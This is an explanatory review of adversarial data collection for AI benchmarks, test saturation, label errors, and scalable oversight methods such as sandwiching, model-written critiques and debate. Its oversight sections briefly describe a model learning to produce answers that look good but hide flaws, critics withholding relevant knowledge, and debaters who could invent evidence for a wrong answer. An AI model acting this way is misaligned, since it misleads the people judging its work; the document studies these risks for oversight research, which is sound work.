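# The scarcity of expert annotators once AI models surpass them

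## How adversarial data collection works and what it asks of people

In adversarial data collection, people write questions that a particular AI model answers wrongly. Developers use the questions to test what a model can do and to train the next one. The method took hold in language model research because models kept passing the standard language tests soon after they were published. Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online without specialist training, were the first to write such questions in large numbers. Developers later turned to domain experts, who have professional or doctoral training in the field of the question. Models now pass most of the experts' tests too, so it is no longer obvious who can write the next ones or judge whether the answers are right.

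Here, an item is a question or task together with a way to grade answers to it, usually an answer key. An answer key is a reference answer that a person or program compares with the model's answer. An annotator is anyone developers pay to write items, label them or judge a model's answers.

### The loop

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) set out a version of the procedure that later projects built on. The task was to decide whether a short passage makes a given sentence definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A crowdworker received a passage and one of those three labels, and wrote a sentence to match. The model then labelled the sentence. If it chose the intended label, the worker tried again, up to five times per passage in the first round and ten times in later ones. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its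 name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew what the goose was called. The passage makes that definitely correct, but the model labelled it "neither".

When the model disagrees with the worker who wrote an item, the worker may be the one who is wrong. Two other workers therefore labelled each item the model had apparently missed, and a third labelled it if those two disagreed. The researchers discarded items on which the writer and checkers still differed, and paid a bonus for the ones that passed. They then trained a stronger model on the new items, replaced the old model with it and started the next round.

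Writers try to fool the model, and its answers also determine which of their items are kept. Items that the model gets right are dropped, though some projects make exceptions. In Adversarial NLI, the researchers left these items out of the tests but kept them for training, although nobody had checked them. Other projects loosen the filter further. *Models in the Loop* (2021) describes one that paid a bonus for beating the model but also accepted questions that the model got right. Its annotators still took longer per question than people who wrote with no model to beat.

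Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the loop into an open web platform and introduced a standard measure called the verified fooling rate, which is the number of confirmed model errors divided by the number of items written. The rate depends on both the model and the writers. A lower rate makes each confirmed error more expensive, because failed attempts to fool the model also cost money. They estimated that an Adversarial NLI item cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for items in two ordinary datasets. They expected costs to rise with each round as models became harder to fool, and predicted that linguists with a feel for where models go wrong would become essential.

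### The annotator's two jobs

In adversarial data collection, an annotator must write an item that the model gets wrong and must also know the right answer. These two skills are easy to confuse, but a person can be good at one and hopeless at the other.

In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe how they wrote 100 questions about short passages to try to fool a fixed model. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. An annotator working alone needed about 26 minutes for each success, and a pair needed 46 minutes of combined time. The right answer was seldom in doubt, since it had to be a stretch of text in the passage, but the platform's program still made grading errors because it accepted any answer that shared enough words with the key. For example, when asked what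 a film producer was working on, the model named the film "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The correct answer was a sequel to that film, but the program marked the model right. In 10 of the 100 cases, the annotators fooled the model but got no credit.

Depending on the task, people may run out of examples that fool the model before they lose a reliable way to judge its answers, or the reverse. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) illustrates both cases with two datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten everyday classes. Almost anyone can say what most of them show, but people have nearly run out of pictures that fool the model. The best classifier tested missed only 0.8% of the test images, and the strictest filters left between 13 and 36 pictures, about half of them mislabelled. VQA v2 consists of questions about photographs, with ten human answers each. Each of the six models tested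 failed roughly a third of the questions, so failing items were plentiful, but people often disagreed about the answers. Fewer than half of the ten people had given the official answer for 19% of all questions, and for 66% of the questions that all six models failed. This disagreement does not prove the official answer wrong, but it makes that answer a poor standard for calling a model wrong.

A record of failures alone cannot show whether a task is hard or flawed. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests models on long chains of software commands. On 18 of its 226 combinations of task and length, none of the 19 models ever passed. *APIFlow-Bench* notes that this result is equally consistent with real difficulty and with an instruction that omits something the grader checks, and it leaves the question open.

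### Why developers want items that models fail

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) breaks saturation into two conditions: the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and they are close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

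A score s on a test of n questions has a standard error of about √(s(1−s)/n). On a 400-question test, chance alone could produce a gap of about 2.7 points, which is more than the difference between models scoring 95% and 97%. Akhtar and colleagues compared the first- and fifth-ranked models on 60 language tests and found high or very high saturation on 29. That count depends on their decision to treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which stops very large tests from dominating but widens the margin. When they used the full n, the ranking of tests from least to most saturated barely changed, but fewer than a fifth of the tests stayed in the same category. Mistakes in the answer key also matter near the top of the scale. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) finds that once systems pass 90% at picking the right sense of an ambiguous word, noise in the test labels determines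 their ranking.

Training also requires tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The model learns from the differences between successful and failed attempts. If all attempts succeed or all fail, it learns almost nothing, and *Learning from Failures* (2026) warns that such tasks may contribute no training signal. For a model that solves a task with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this chance is 99% at p = 50% and under 8% at p = 99%.

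Developers therefore sort tasks by how often the current model solves them. The pipeline in *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps only tasks with at least two successes and two failures among the sampled answers. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small reasoning model whose developers filtered the tasks again between major stages, each time using the newest version of the model, which removed tasks that had become easy. It also reports that when a model nears the maximum score, small errors in the checking program or the reference answers can dominate the remaining signal. Tasks that the model fails every time are nearly worthless for this kind of training, although they are ideal for a test that must leave room for progress.

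Systems that improve themselves need new tasks for a related reason. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, built a program that rewrites its own method of proving theorems. Lean, an automated proof checker, verified each proof. In one run, the program practised on a fixed set of 76 problems. In the other, the system replaced problems that every current version had solved, and moved to harder ones once its best version had mastered a level. After 15 generations, the best version from the changing set solved 45.1% of a separate group of problems, against 32.0% for the best from the fixed set and 12.7% at the start. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of pressure on the fixed run's programs to broaden their skills once they had solved a stable part of the set. The evidence is thin, because there was only one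 run of each kind. The comparison also favours the changing run, because they tested nine of its versions and only two from the fixed run.

New tasks also help check such systems. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) counts a gain as self-improvement only to the extent that it persists on tasks the system did not see while revising itself, and treats the rest as fitting to the practice set. *BenchEvolver* (2026) concludes that any fixed test will eventually saturate, and proposes an ongoing process for making new tasks instead of a single release.

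### The arithmetic of the filter

A short calculation shows what happens to the loop as the model improves. Let e be the share of drafts with a faulty question or a faulty key, and let a be the model's accuracy on the sound drafts. Assume that the model never matches a faulty key, so that every faulty draft looks like a failure of the model. Then a share (1−e)(1−a) of all drafts are sound items that the model really fails, and a further share e are faulty items that pass for the same thing. It follows that

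- one sound failing item takes, on average, 1 / ((1−e)(1−a)) drafts;
- the faulty share of all failing items is e / (e + (1−e)(1−a)).

With 5% of drafts faulty, the figures run as follows.

| Model's accuracy on sound items | Drafts per sound failing item | Faulty share of failing items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 | 9.5% |
| 80% | 5.3 | 21% |
| 90% | 10.5 | 34% |
| 95% | 21 | 51% |
| 99% | 105 | 84% |

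The middle column measures labour, and it doubles each time the model's error rate halves. More careful writing hardly reduces it, since the last row would still be 100 with no faulty drafts. The right-hand column depends on how the model's error rate compares with the writers' own. The two kinds of failing item are equally common when 1−a equals e/(1−e), here a little over 5%, which is roughly where the model errs on sound items as often as people err in writing them. Below that error rate, a "failure" is more often due to a faulty item than to a mistake by the model. To hold the faulty share to 10% with a model that is 99% accurate, the writers could produce only about one faulty draft in 900.

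Five per cent is a modest guess for e. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten finished, widely used test sets. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists several kinds of fault: grading rules that reward following a task's literal wording over its intent, mistakes carried over from older tests into new ones, and questions with no single best answer.

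Guo measured the effect directly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, 28% of those that one standard classifier missed, and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in a group missed. Only 11% of the images that all 66 missed were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a builder of hard tests hopes to find.

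The calculation exaggerates the share of misses that are mislabelled because it assumes that a model never matches a wrong label. In the same data, the standard classifier missed a quarter of the images, and 28% of those misses were mislabelled. The figure would have been 44% if the classifier had never matched a wrong label. Single classifiers typically matched about half of the wrong labels. A model may match one because it has learned the same mistake or, on a multiple-choice test, by luck. The right-hand column of the table is therefore an upper bound for drafts that nobody has reviewed.

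Writers also adapt, which the sum leaves out. In the solo sessions of Romero Diaz and colleagues, the ratio of successes rose from 0 in the first session to 0.61 in the fourth, although the model stayed the same. So a is the model's accuracy on questions from people who have studied it, which can be far below its accuracy on ordinary questions. Retraining the model partly offsets this advantage. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran the loop for 20 rounds. The fooling rate fell when they updated the model after each round and stayed roughly level when they didn't. Trying to fool a model may also lower the quality of drafts. Of 11,000 sentences that people wrote with no model present, 70% passed the checkers' review, compared with 63% of the same number written against the updated model.

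Review lowers the share of faulty items because checkers remove some of them. If they catch four out of five and pass every sound one, the faulty share drops from 51% to 17% when the model is 95% accurate. When the model is 99% accurate, it drops from 84% to 51%, so about half the items are still faulty even after good checkers have reviewed them. Review may have helped in AdVQA, a set of picture questions that people wrote to fool models. Guo expected more disputed answers there than in VQA v2 but found fewer, 10.5% against 19.2%, perhaps because the builders had removed questions that annotators judged invalid. Those annotators could look at the picture to judge a question, but a checker who cannot work out the answer will find it hard to tell a faulty answer key from a difficult question.

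## 2017 to 2022: crowdworkers write items to fool language models

Adversarial collection grew out of contests between people who built language systems and people who tried to break them. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of adversarial reading tests to 2013. In a 2017 contest called Build It Break It, some teams trained models and others wrote examples to defeat them. Over the next two years, researchers asked quiz enthusiasts to write trivia questions that computers would get wrong, and asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a filter would miss. The filter became harder to fool after each round of retraining on the crowdworkers' attempts.

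Researchers turned to these methods partly because ordinary tests became too easy so quickly. Computers took around 15 years to approach human performance on a standard set of handwritten digits, but only about a year on GLUE, a suite of language tasks from 2018. Bowman and Dahl recount in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that the organisers of GLUE's successor then asked other researchers for harder tasks. They had to leave out most of the submissions because BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers.

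Models could also get high scores by using shortcuts. In the first large set of questions about pictures, "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions that began with "how many", so a model could do well on them without using the picture. Researchers hoped that people trying to fool a live model would notice such shortcuts and write items that exposed them.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

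Nie and colleagues ran their loop three times. In the first round, workers wrote against BERT, trained on two ordinary collections of inference items. In the second, they wrote against RoBERTa, a stronger version of BERT, with a fact-checking dataset and the items from round one added to the training data. For the third round, the researchers also added the items from round two. For each of the later rounds, they trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for every attempt, so that workers could not exploit one copy's quirks. The passages came from Wikipedia until the third round, which added news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to articles.

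| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Items on which model and writer disagreed | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Confirmed model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Tries per passage, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 7.4 (5) |
| Seconds per confirmed error, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) | 337 (190) |

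The Wikipedia figures give the fairest comparison, because the new genres in round three were less familiar to the model. On Wikipedia passages, the rate of confirmed errors fell by more than half between the first two rounds and by another seventh in the third. The average time per confirmed error rose by nearly 80% and then levelled off. The average number of tries rose partly because the researchers raised the limit on tries after round one, but the median, which that limit doesn't affect, still doubled from two to four. The researchers also raised pay as the rounds became harder.

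These figures fit the earlier calculation about faulty items. Checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent model errors in round one, but only 49% in each of the later rounds. The unconfirmed errors stayed between 9% and 11% of everything the workers wrote, while the model made fewer real mistakes.

The workers also changed their methods. In a sample of round-one items, 38% involved reasoning about numbers and dates, and that share fell in each later round. By round three, workers relied more on word meanings, wordplay and outside knowledge.

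Even after training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 74%, 49% and 44% on the three resulting tests, where guessing would score 33%. A version that was given only the workers' sentences, without the passages, scored within three points of it on the last two. Nie and colleagues concluded that they could always collect another round if models saturated the test.

The scores were also an early sign that these tests depend on which model the workers were trying to fool. Workers targeted BERT in round one, and on that round's test XLNet scored six points lower than RoBERTa, which had the same training data. They targeted RoBERTa in rounds two and three, and on those tests XLNet scored two and four points higher than RoBERTa, respectively.

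### Beat the AI and the choice of model

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) studied this dependence by collecting 12,000 questions written to fool each of three reading models: BiDAF (which predates BERT), BERT and RoBERTa. Workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer in the text. On SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, the three models scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 respectively on F1, which measures word overlap between a model's answer and the reference answer.

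Workers beat BiDAF in 59% of attempts, BERT in 47% and RoBERTa in 44%. They took about 9 minutes to produce a batch of up to five winning questions against BiDAF, 12 against BERT and 11 against RoBERTa. The project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents a question, including training workers and checking answers.

The extra labour was therefore modest, but the questions also became harder for people to answer. Bartolo and colleagues counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other workers checking it gave a matching answer. This was true of 88% of the questions written against BiDAF, 85% for BERT and 83% for RoBERTa. After the researchers discarded the unanswerable questions, a randomly chosen checker's F1 score still fell from 78.5 on the BiDAF questions to 73.7 on the RoBERTa ones. Either harder or lower-quality questions could explain the drop.

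Some of the questions fooled BERT only because of chance in how it was trained. When the researchers retrained it on the same data from a different random starting point, it gave the exact answer to about 19% of the questions that the original had always missed. Better models did much better still. After training on adversarial questions, RoBERTa scored 73 on the questions written to fool BiDAF, on which BiDAF had scored about 5 and people about 78.

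Questions written to beat a weaker model were still useful for training a stronger one. A RoBERTa model trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions scored 22 on the questions written to beat RoBERTa. Training it instead on questions written to beat BiDAF, an older model, raised this to 39.9, almost as high as the 41.0 from training on questions written to beat RoBERTa. However, RoBERTa's score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 82.8 with SQuAD training data to 80.0, 75.1 and 72.1 with questions written to beat successively stronger models. Adding the full SQuAD training set removed this loss.

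In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that items from the existing collections Adversarial NLI and Beat the AI lowered scores more when the writers had been trying to fool a stronger model. The items also lowered the targeted model's scores disproportionately, so a ranking based on such a test is unfair to that model.

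### Dynabench and the case against it

Facebook launched Dynabench in 2020 with four tasks: inference, reading comprehension, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Kiela and colleagues planned to keep repeating the loop on each task, always against the best current model. Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021), a post publicizing an extension to the platform, went further and advertised "steadily evolving benchmarks that won't saturate".

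Kiela and colleagues were more open about the expense. They defended the price of about a dollar an item as a bet that each one would be worth more to researchers, and noted that a test that lasted longer could be better value. They also hoped that volunteers would compete for places on a leaderboard. For hate speech, one of the four tasks, the organisers had already hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers because the material was so complex.

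Bowman and Dahl agreed that language tests were broken, but argued that collecting items that models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. Suppose a test consists only of items that model A got wrong. Model B can then beat A by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the test leaves out every item that A got right and B would miss. Developers could seek this advantage by avoiding A's training data. Such a test also leaves out skills that the task requires but A has already mastered, which makes it less varied and less representative of the task.

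They preferred fixed tests that cover the whole range of a skill, have reliable labels, contain enough items to detect small differences and come with separate measures of social bias. Such tests are also expensive. By their account, telling 98% accuracy from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as telling 80% from 81%. They estimated that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions about how fast people work.

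Kiela and colleagues answered some of these objections. An organiser can put several different kinds of model in the loop, which makes the items less specific to any one of them. Developers can also test each new model on every past round and on good fixed tests, as programmers keep their old software tests. Kiela and colleagues conceded that they could not account for future models, but assumed that a varied group of current models would be a reasonable stand-in if its members were already good at the task.

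The XLNet scores and the results of Phang and colleagues support Bowman and Dahl's objection to ranking models with a filtered test. The objection is weaker against the fooling rate itself, because people attack each model directly and no other model affects which of its mistakes count. Bowman and Dahl accepted competitions of this sort, in which organisers compare how hard it is to find valid items that each system gets wrong. The drawback is that people have to write new items for every model.

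### Whether trying to fool a model produces better training data

Kaushik and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to isolate the effect of the model in the loop. One group of workers wrote questions to fool the model BERT, another wrote questions to fool the model ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same passages and earned the same base pay, and the first two groups received an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. The project involved 984 workers, lasted seven months and cost about $50,000.

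For each of the two models, the researchers then built three training sets of equal size. One held questions that had fooled the model, another held a random sample of all the adversarial writers' questions, and the last held questions from the group that wrote without a model.

Adversarial training data worked better than ordinary data on adversarial tests but usually worse on other tests. RoBERTa gave the exact answer to the Beat the AI questions 6 to 9 points more often after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. On nine of 12 other reading datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on the ordinary questions, and the gap exceeded ten points on six. On a set of biomedical questions, for example, it gave the exact answer 35% of the time after training on ordinary questions and 24% after training on adversarial questions.

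Models trained on the random samples also usually did better than models trained on the questions that had fooled a model. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. If so, a developer who pays extra for each confirmed failure gets an item that is useful for testing but perhaps no better for training. Nie and colleagues had found the opposite for natural language inference, where confirmed model errors were much more valuable than the remaining items. But nobody had checked the labels of those remaining items, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of label accuracy.

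A single round may also be too short to show the benefits. Wallace and colleagues tested this possibility with a 20-round study, which they kept affordable by using only ten paragraphs from old books. In each round, three groups of workers each wrote 550 sentences. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round. Eight researchers wrote about 1,000 test sentences on the same paragraphs without a model.

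Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but its benefits soon levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on data from the updated loop reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people, and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. The adversarial sentences cost about twice as much each, but fewer were needed for the same accuracy. They were also longer, more varied and more complex in structure, which partly eases the worry that adversarial writing narrows a dataset. The data also helped a newer model that was not in the loop.

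None of this answered the objection about ordinary data, because the test used the same ten paragraphs as the training. On two inference tests from other sources, the models from all three groups scored about the same as the model the researchers started from.

*Models in the Loop*, by contrast, found that a model trained on 2,000 adversarial questions scored 58.8 on outside reading datasets, while one trained on 2,000 ordinary questions scored 52.0. The datasets came from the same collection that Kaushik and colleagues had used. One possible reason is that the adversarial set included questions that had failed to fool the model, which Kaushik and colleagues had also found to be better for training. The paper itself points to the small amount of data, which may make variety more valuable. Across the studies, training on adversarial data fairly consistently improves performance on other adversarial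 questions, but its effect on ordinary ones seems to depend on the amount of data and what else is in the training set.

### Crowdworkers get a model of their own

The main experiment in *Models in the Loop* gives the clearest evidence that, before chat models arrived, crowdworkers were running out of ways to fool models. They wrote questions to fool the best reading model then on Dynabench, a version of ELECTRA trained on SQuAD, the Beat the AI questions and a large set of machine-written ones. Only 1.86% of the workers' questions were confirmed model errors, and each error took about 81 minutes of work. An earlier project had measured 8.8% against RoBERTa. *Models in the Loop* attributes most of the drop to a more robust model and stricter checking.

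The researchers then trained BART, a text-generating model, to write a question for a given passage and answer, and gave it to workers as an assistant. A worker could accept its suggestion, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. In some versions, the system first tested the suggested questions on the target model and showed workers the ones it answered worst. Some versions also suggested the answer. In these, the program searched for a weakness in the target model, and the worker judged whether the resulting question was fair and fixed it if necessary.

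The fastest version combined both features with an assistant trained on the Beat the AI questions. The share of confirmed errors rose to 9.46%, five times the unaided rate, and the time per confirmed error fell to about 11 minutes. Much of the improvement came from choosing suggestions that the target model answered badly. With an assistant trained only on ordinary SQuAD questions, the rate was 2.25% when workers saw its most probable suggestions and 4.66% when they saw the ones the target answered worst.

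Training a model on the questions that were quickest to produce, instead of on unaided adversarial questions, raised its score on the hardest Beat the AI set from 26.9 to 30.3 but lowered its score on outside datasets from 58.8 to 55.2.

The method also relied on people being able to check the questions. The three checkers agreed only moderately, even though checking should have been easy because every answer was a stretch of text in a short passage. They scored 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

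### Dynabench after 2021, and the arrival of chat models

Facebook later stopped running Dynabench. The code repository of Kiela and colleagues now redirects contributors to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs standard tests of computing hardware. MLCommons set up a working group to develop the platform, which would host tests of datasets and of methods for improving them, as well as attempts to fool models.

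Romero Diaz and colleagues used the platform in 2022 for a contest at a workshop on adversarial collection. They were trained in linguistics, but they judged many of their questions that fooled the model to be unnatural and probably unhelpful for real use. One trick was to ask for the "full location" of a television plot, because the model tended to give short answers that left out part of the location. They found it easier to write good questions about subjects they knew, and suggested that future projects recruit experts for technical passages and use crowdworkers for general-knowledge ones.

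OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Chat models write free-form answers on almost any subject, which made it harder to decide when a worker had fooled the model. Dynabench had begun with tasks where the answer was a label or a stretch of text, which a program could compare with the worker's own answer. For free-form answers, Kiela and colleagues had proposed either turning the task into multiple choice or asking the annotator whether the answer was good enough. The second option works only if the annotator knows enough about the subject to judge.

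The supply of questions was a problem too. Bowman and Dahl had observed that most annotation for language tests required only fluency in the language. Crowdworkers were suited to this work as long as they understood everyday text better than the models did, but by 2021 their questions were producing fewer than one confirmed model error in every 50. Specialist knowledge was a more promising source of difficult questions, but most crowdworkers could neither write nor check such questions, and from 2023 the builders of new tests increasingly recruited domain experts.

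## 2021 to 2024: first experiments with supervisors weaker than the model

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, began working on the shortage of competent annotators before it happened. Their concern came from the usual way of training chat models, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare several answers from a model and mark which they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, and then train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This rewards the answers that annotators approve of, which are the good answers only as long as annotators can tell good answers from bad ones.

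Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if evaluators don't check carefully, a model might learn to write answers that look good but contain systematic flaws. More annotators of the same kind would not solve this, because they would tend to miss the same flaws. Careful checking may sometimes be impossible. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where nobody could reliably judge whether the code is safe to run.

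Scalable oversight methods let people correctly judge a model's work when they could not do so unaided. From 2021 to 2024, researchers tried giving the judge a model to talk to, a model that criticises answers, or two models that argue with each other. Burns and colleagues instead gave the supervisor no help and measured what a stronger model learned from the supervisor's flawed labels. The strongest models in these experiments were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. Much better models have since replaced them, so the accuracies below are out of date, but researchers still use several of the experimental designs.

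### Sandwiching

No model in 2021 was better than people at most tasks, so researchers could not directly test how to supervise such a model. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested practising on models that were already better than some people at some tasks. For example, GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had been trained on far more text about illness than a typical internet forum user has read, but by default it imitated such a user instead of giving the best advice it could.

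Cotra proposed choosing a task that a model did better than one group of people but worse than another. She called this sandwiching. The less capable group would try to train or question the model until it did as well as it would under the more capable group's supervision. For example, people who could not program would try to train a model to write short programs, and researchers would compare it with a model trained by software engineers. Similarly, people who barely knew French would train a model to translate French into English. Cotra excluded tasks like the board game Go, where a program can tell who won and a model can surpass the best players without anyone judging its moves.

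*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental procedure. The non-experts may use no help from experts, including anything experts have already written. The experts take part only at the end of each cycle, when they judge how well the non-experts did. Researchers then revise the method and repeat the cycle, hoping to find methods that work on the first attempt and that people could use on tasks where no experts are left to check the result.

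Their own trial was simpler, with existing answer keys in place of the experts and participants who could chat with the model but not retrain it. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes per question, while the model, a chat assistant from the AI company Anthropic, had the full text.

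Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participant with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
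| Weighted vote of four participants with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert accuracy, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants who used the model scored about ten points or more above both the model alone and their own unaided scores. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option separately, clearing the conversation in between, and looked for contradictions. For the stories, they asked for a quotation they could look up.

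The trial was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which of their strategies worked. Access to the model also raised their confidence, sometimes too much. The weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the MMLU questions, but was right on only 81% of those.

The 2022 results also leave out one hired annotator from each group of five. Without the model, these two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, higher than the votes of their colleagues who had its help. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can provide.

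### Critiques written by models

Questioning a model well takes time and skill. A critic, a model trained to point out flaws in answers, does part of this work for the annotator. The approach assumes that checking a specific complaint is easier than finding the flaw.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques written by a model help people find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a longer text, such as the setting of a story. Annotators listed every flaw they could find, and those shown up to eight critiques listed about 50% more than those shown none. When the model had also written the summaries, annotators found flaws in 54% of them without critiques and 78% with critiques.

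To check whether the lists were longer only because annotators accepted bad complaints, other annotators wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw they had hidden in each. Annotators found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it, still less than half. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques and 73% of the unassisted ones to be valid, so the extra complaints were about as accurate as the rest.

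Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could detect a flawed answer with how well they could explain the flaw. The results suggested that models sometimes had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. The researchers found no clear sign that the gap between detection and explanation closed as models grew, which matters because an annotator can use only the knowledge that the critique contains.

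Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to harder material and trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review computer code. They collected most of its training data adversarially, by having contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that the current version of the critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule. The researchers updated the critic twice during collection, and each time the contractors had to insert bugs that the new version could miss.

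This arrangement avoids a difficulty of ordinary adversarial collection, because a contractor who plants a bug knows where it is, even if they could never have found it in someone else's code. The contractor's description of the bug then serves as an answer key for judging the critics. Critics trained only on reviews of unedited code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this was because contractors agreed less about which review was better when they had no known bug to look for.

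CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught far more than the contractors did. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred model-written reviews to human ones in 63% of cases. An annotator had already caught each of those errors, so the comparison leaves out the ones that people miss.

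To look for missed errors, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated flawless, most of which involved no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second annotator reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. Some of the difference probably comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

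The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, much more often than people did. Contractors who worked from its reviews deleted some of these. Contractors and critic together caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. An annotator who cannot tell real bugs from imaginary ones could not correct the critic in this way, and some of the contractors already lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.

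### Debate

When a judge can't tell whether a critique is right, a second model can criticise the critique. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues developed this idea into a proposal called debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped that telling the truth would be the best strategy for both debaters, because each would expose the other's false claims.

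Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) recount in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that, in early tests, short debates between people did not significantly help judges choose answers to QuALITY questions. A 2023 study had more success with skilled human debaters, but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the first strong result with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges saw a QuALITY question and two possible answers, but not the story. Two models that could read the story argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. They could quote from the story, and a program marked quotations as verified if they matched the text. To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of each and used another model to choose among them.

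For comparison, they ran consultancy, a protocol in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The researchers assigned this model the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges came close to the 89% that people in an earlier study had scored with the full text. The model judge still fell well short of the 92.5% it scored when it could read the story. The human judges also knew fairly well when they were right. After one version of the debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were correct.

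Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants, which argue without an opponent, made it less accurate. Training a model to win approval makes it more persuasive, so this result is the best evidence in the study that debate might still help judges after such training.

The verified quotations may explain much of this result, though. Kenton and colleagues point out that, in one of Khan and colleagues' comparisons, judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. If no program had checked the quotations, a debater could have invented a story that fitted the wrong answer. The judges also lacked only information, whereas showing more of the text may not help an annotator who can't follow an advanced proof.

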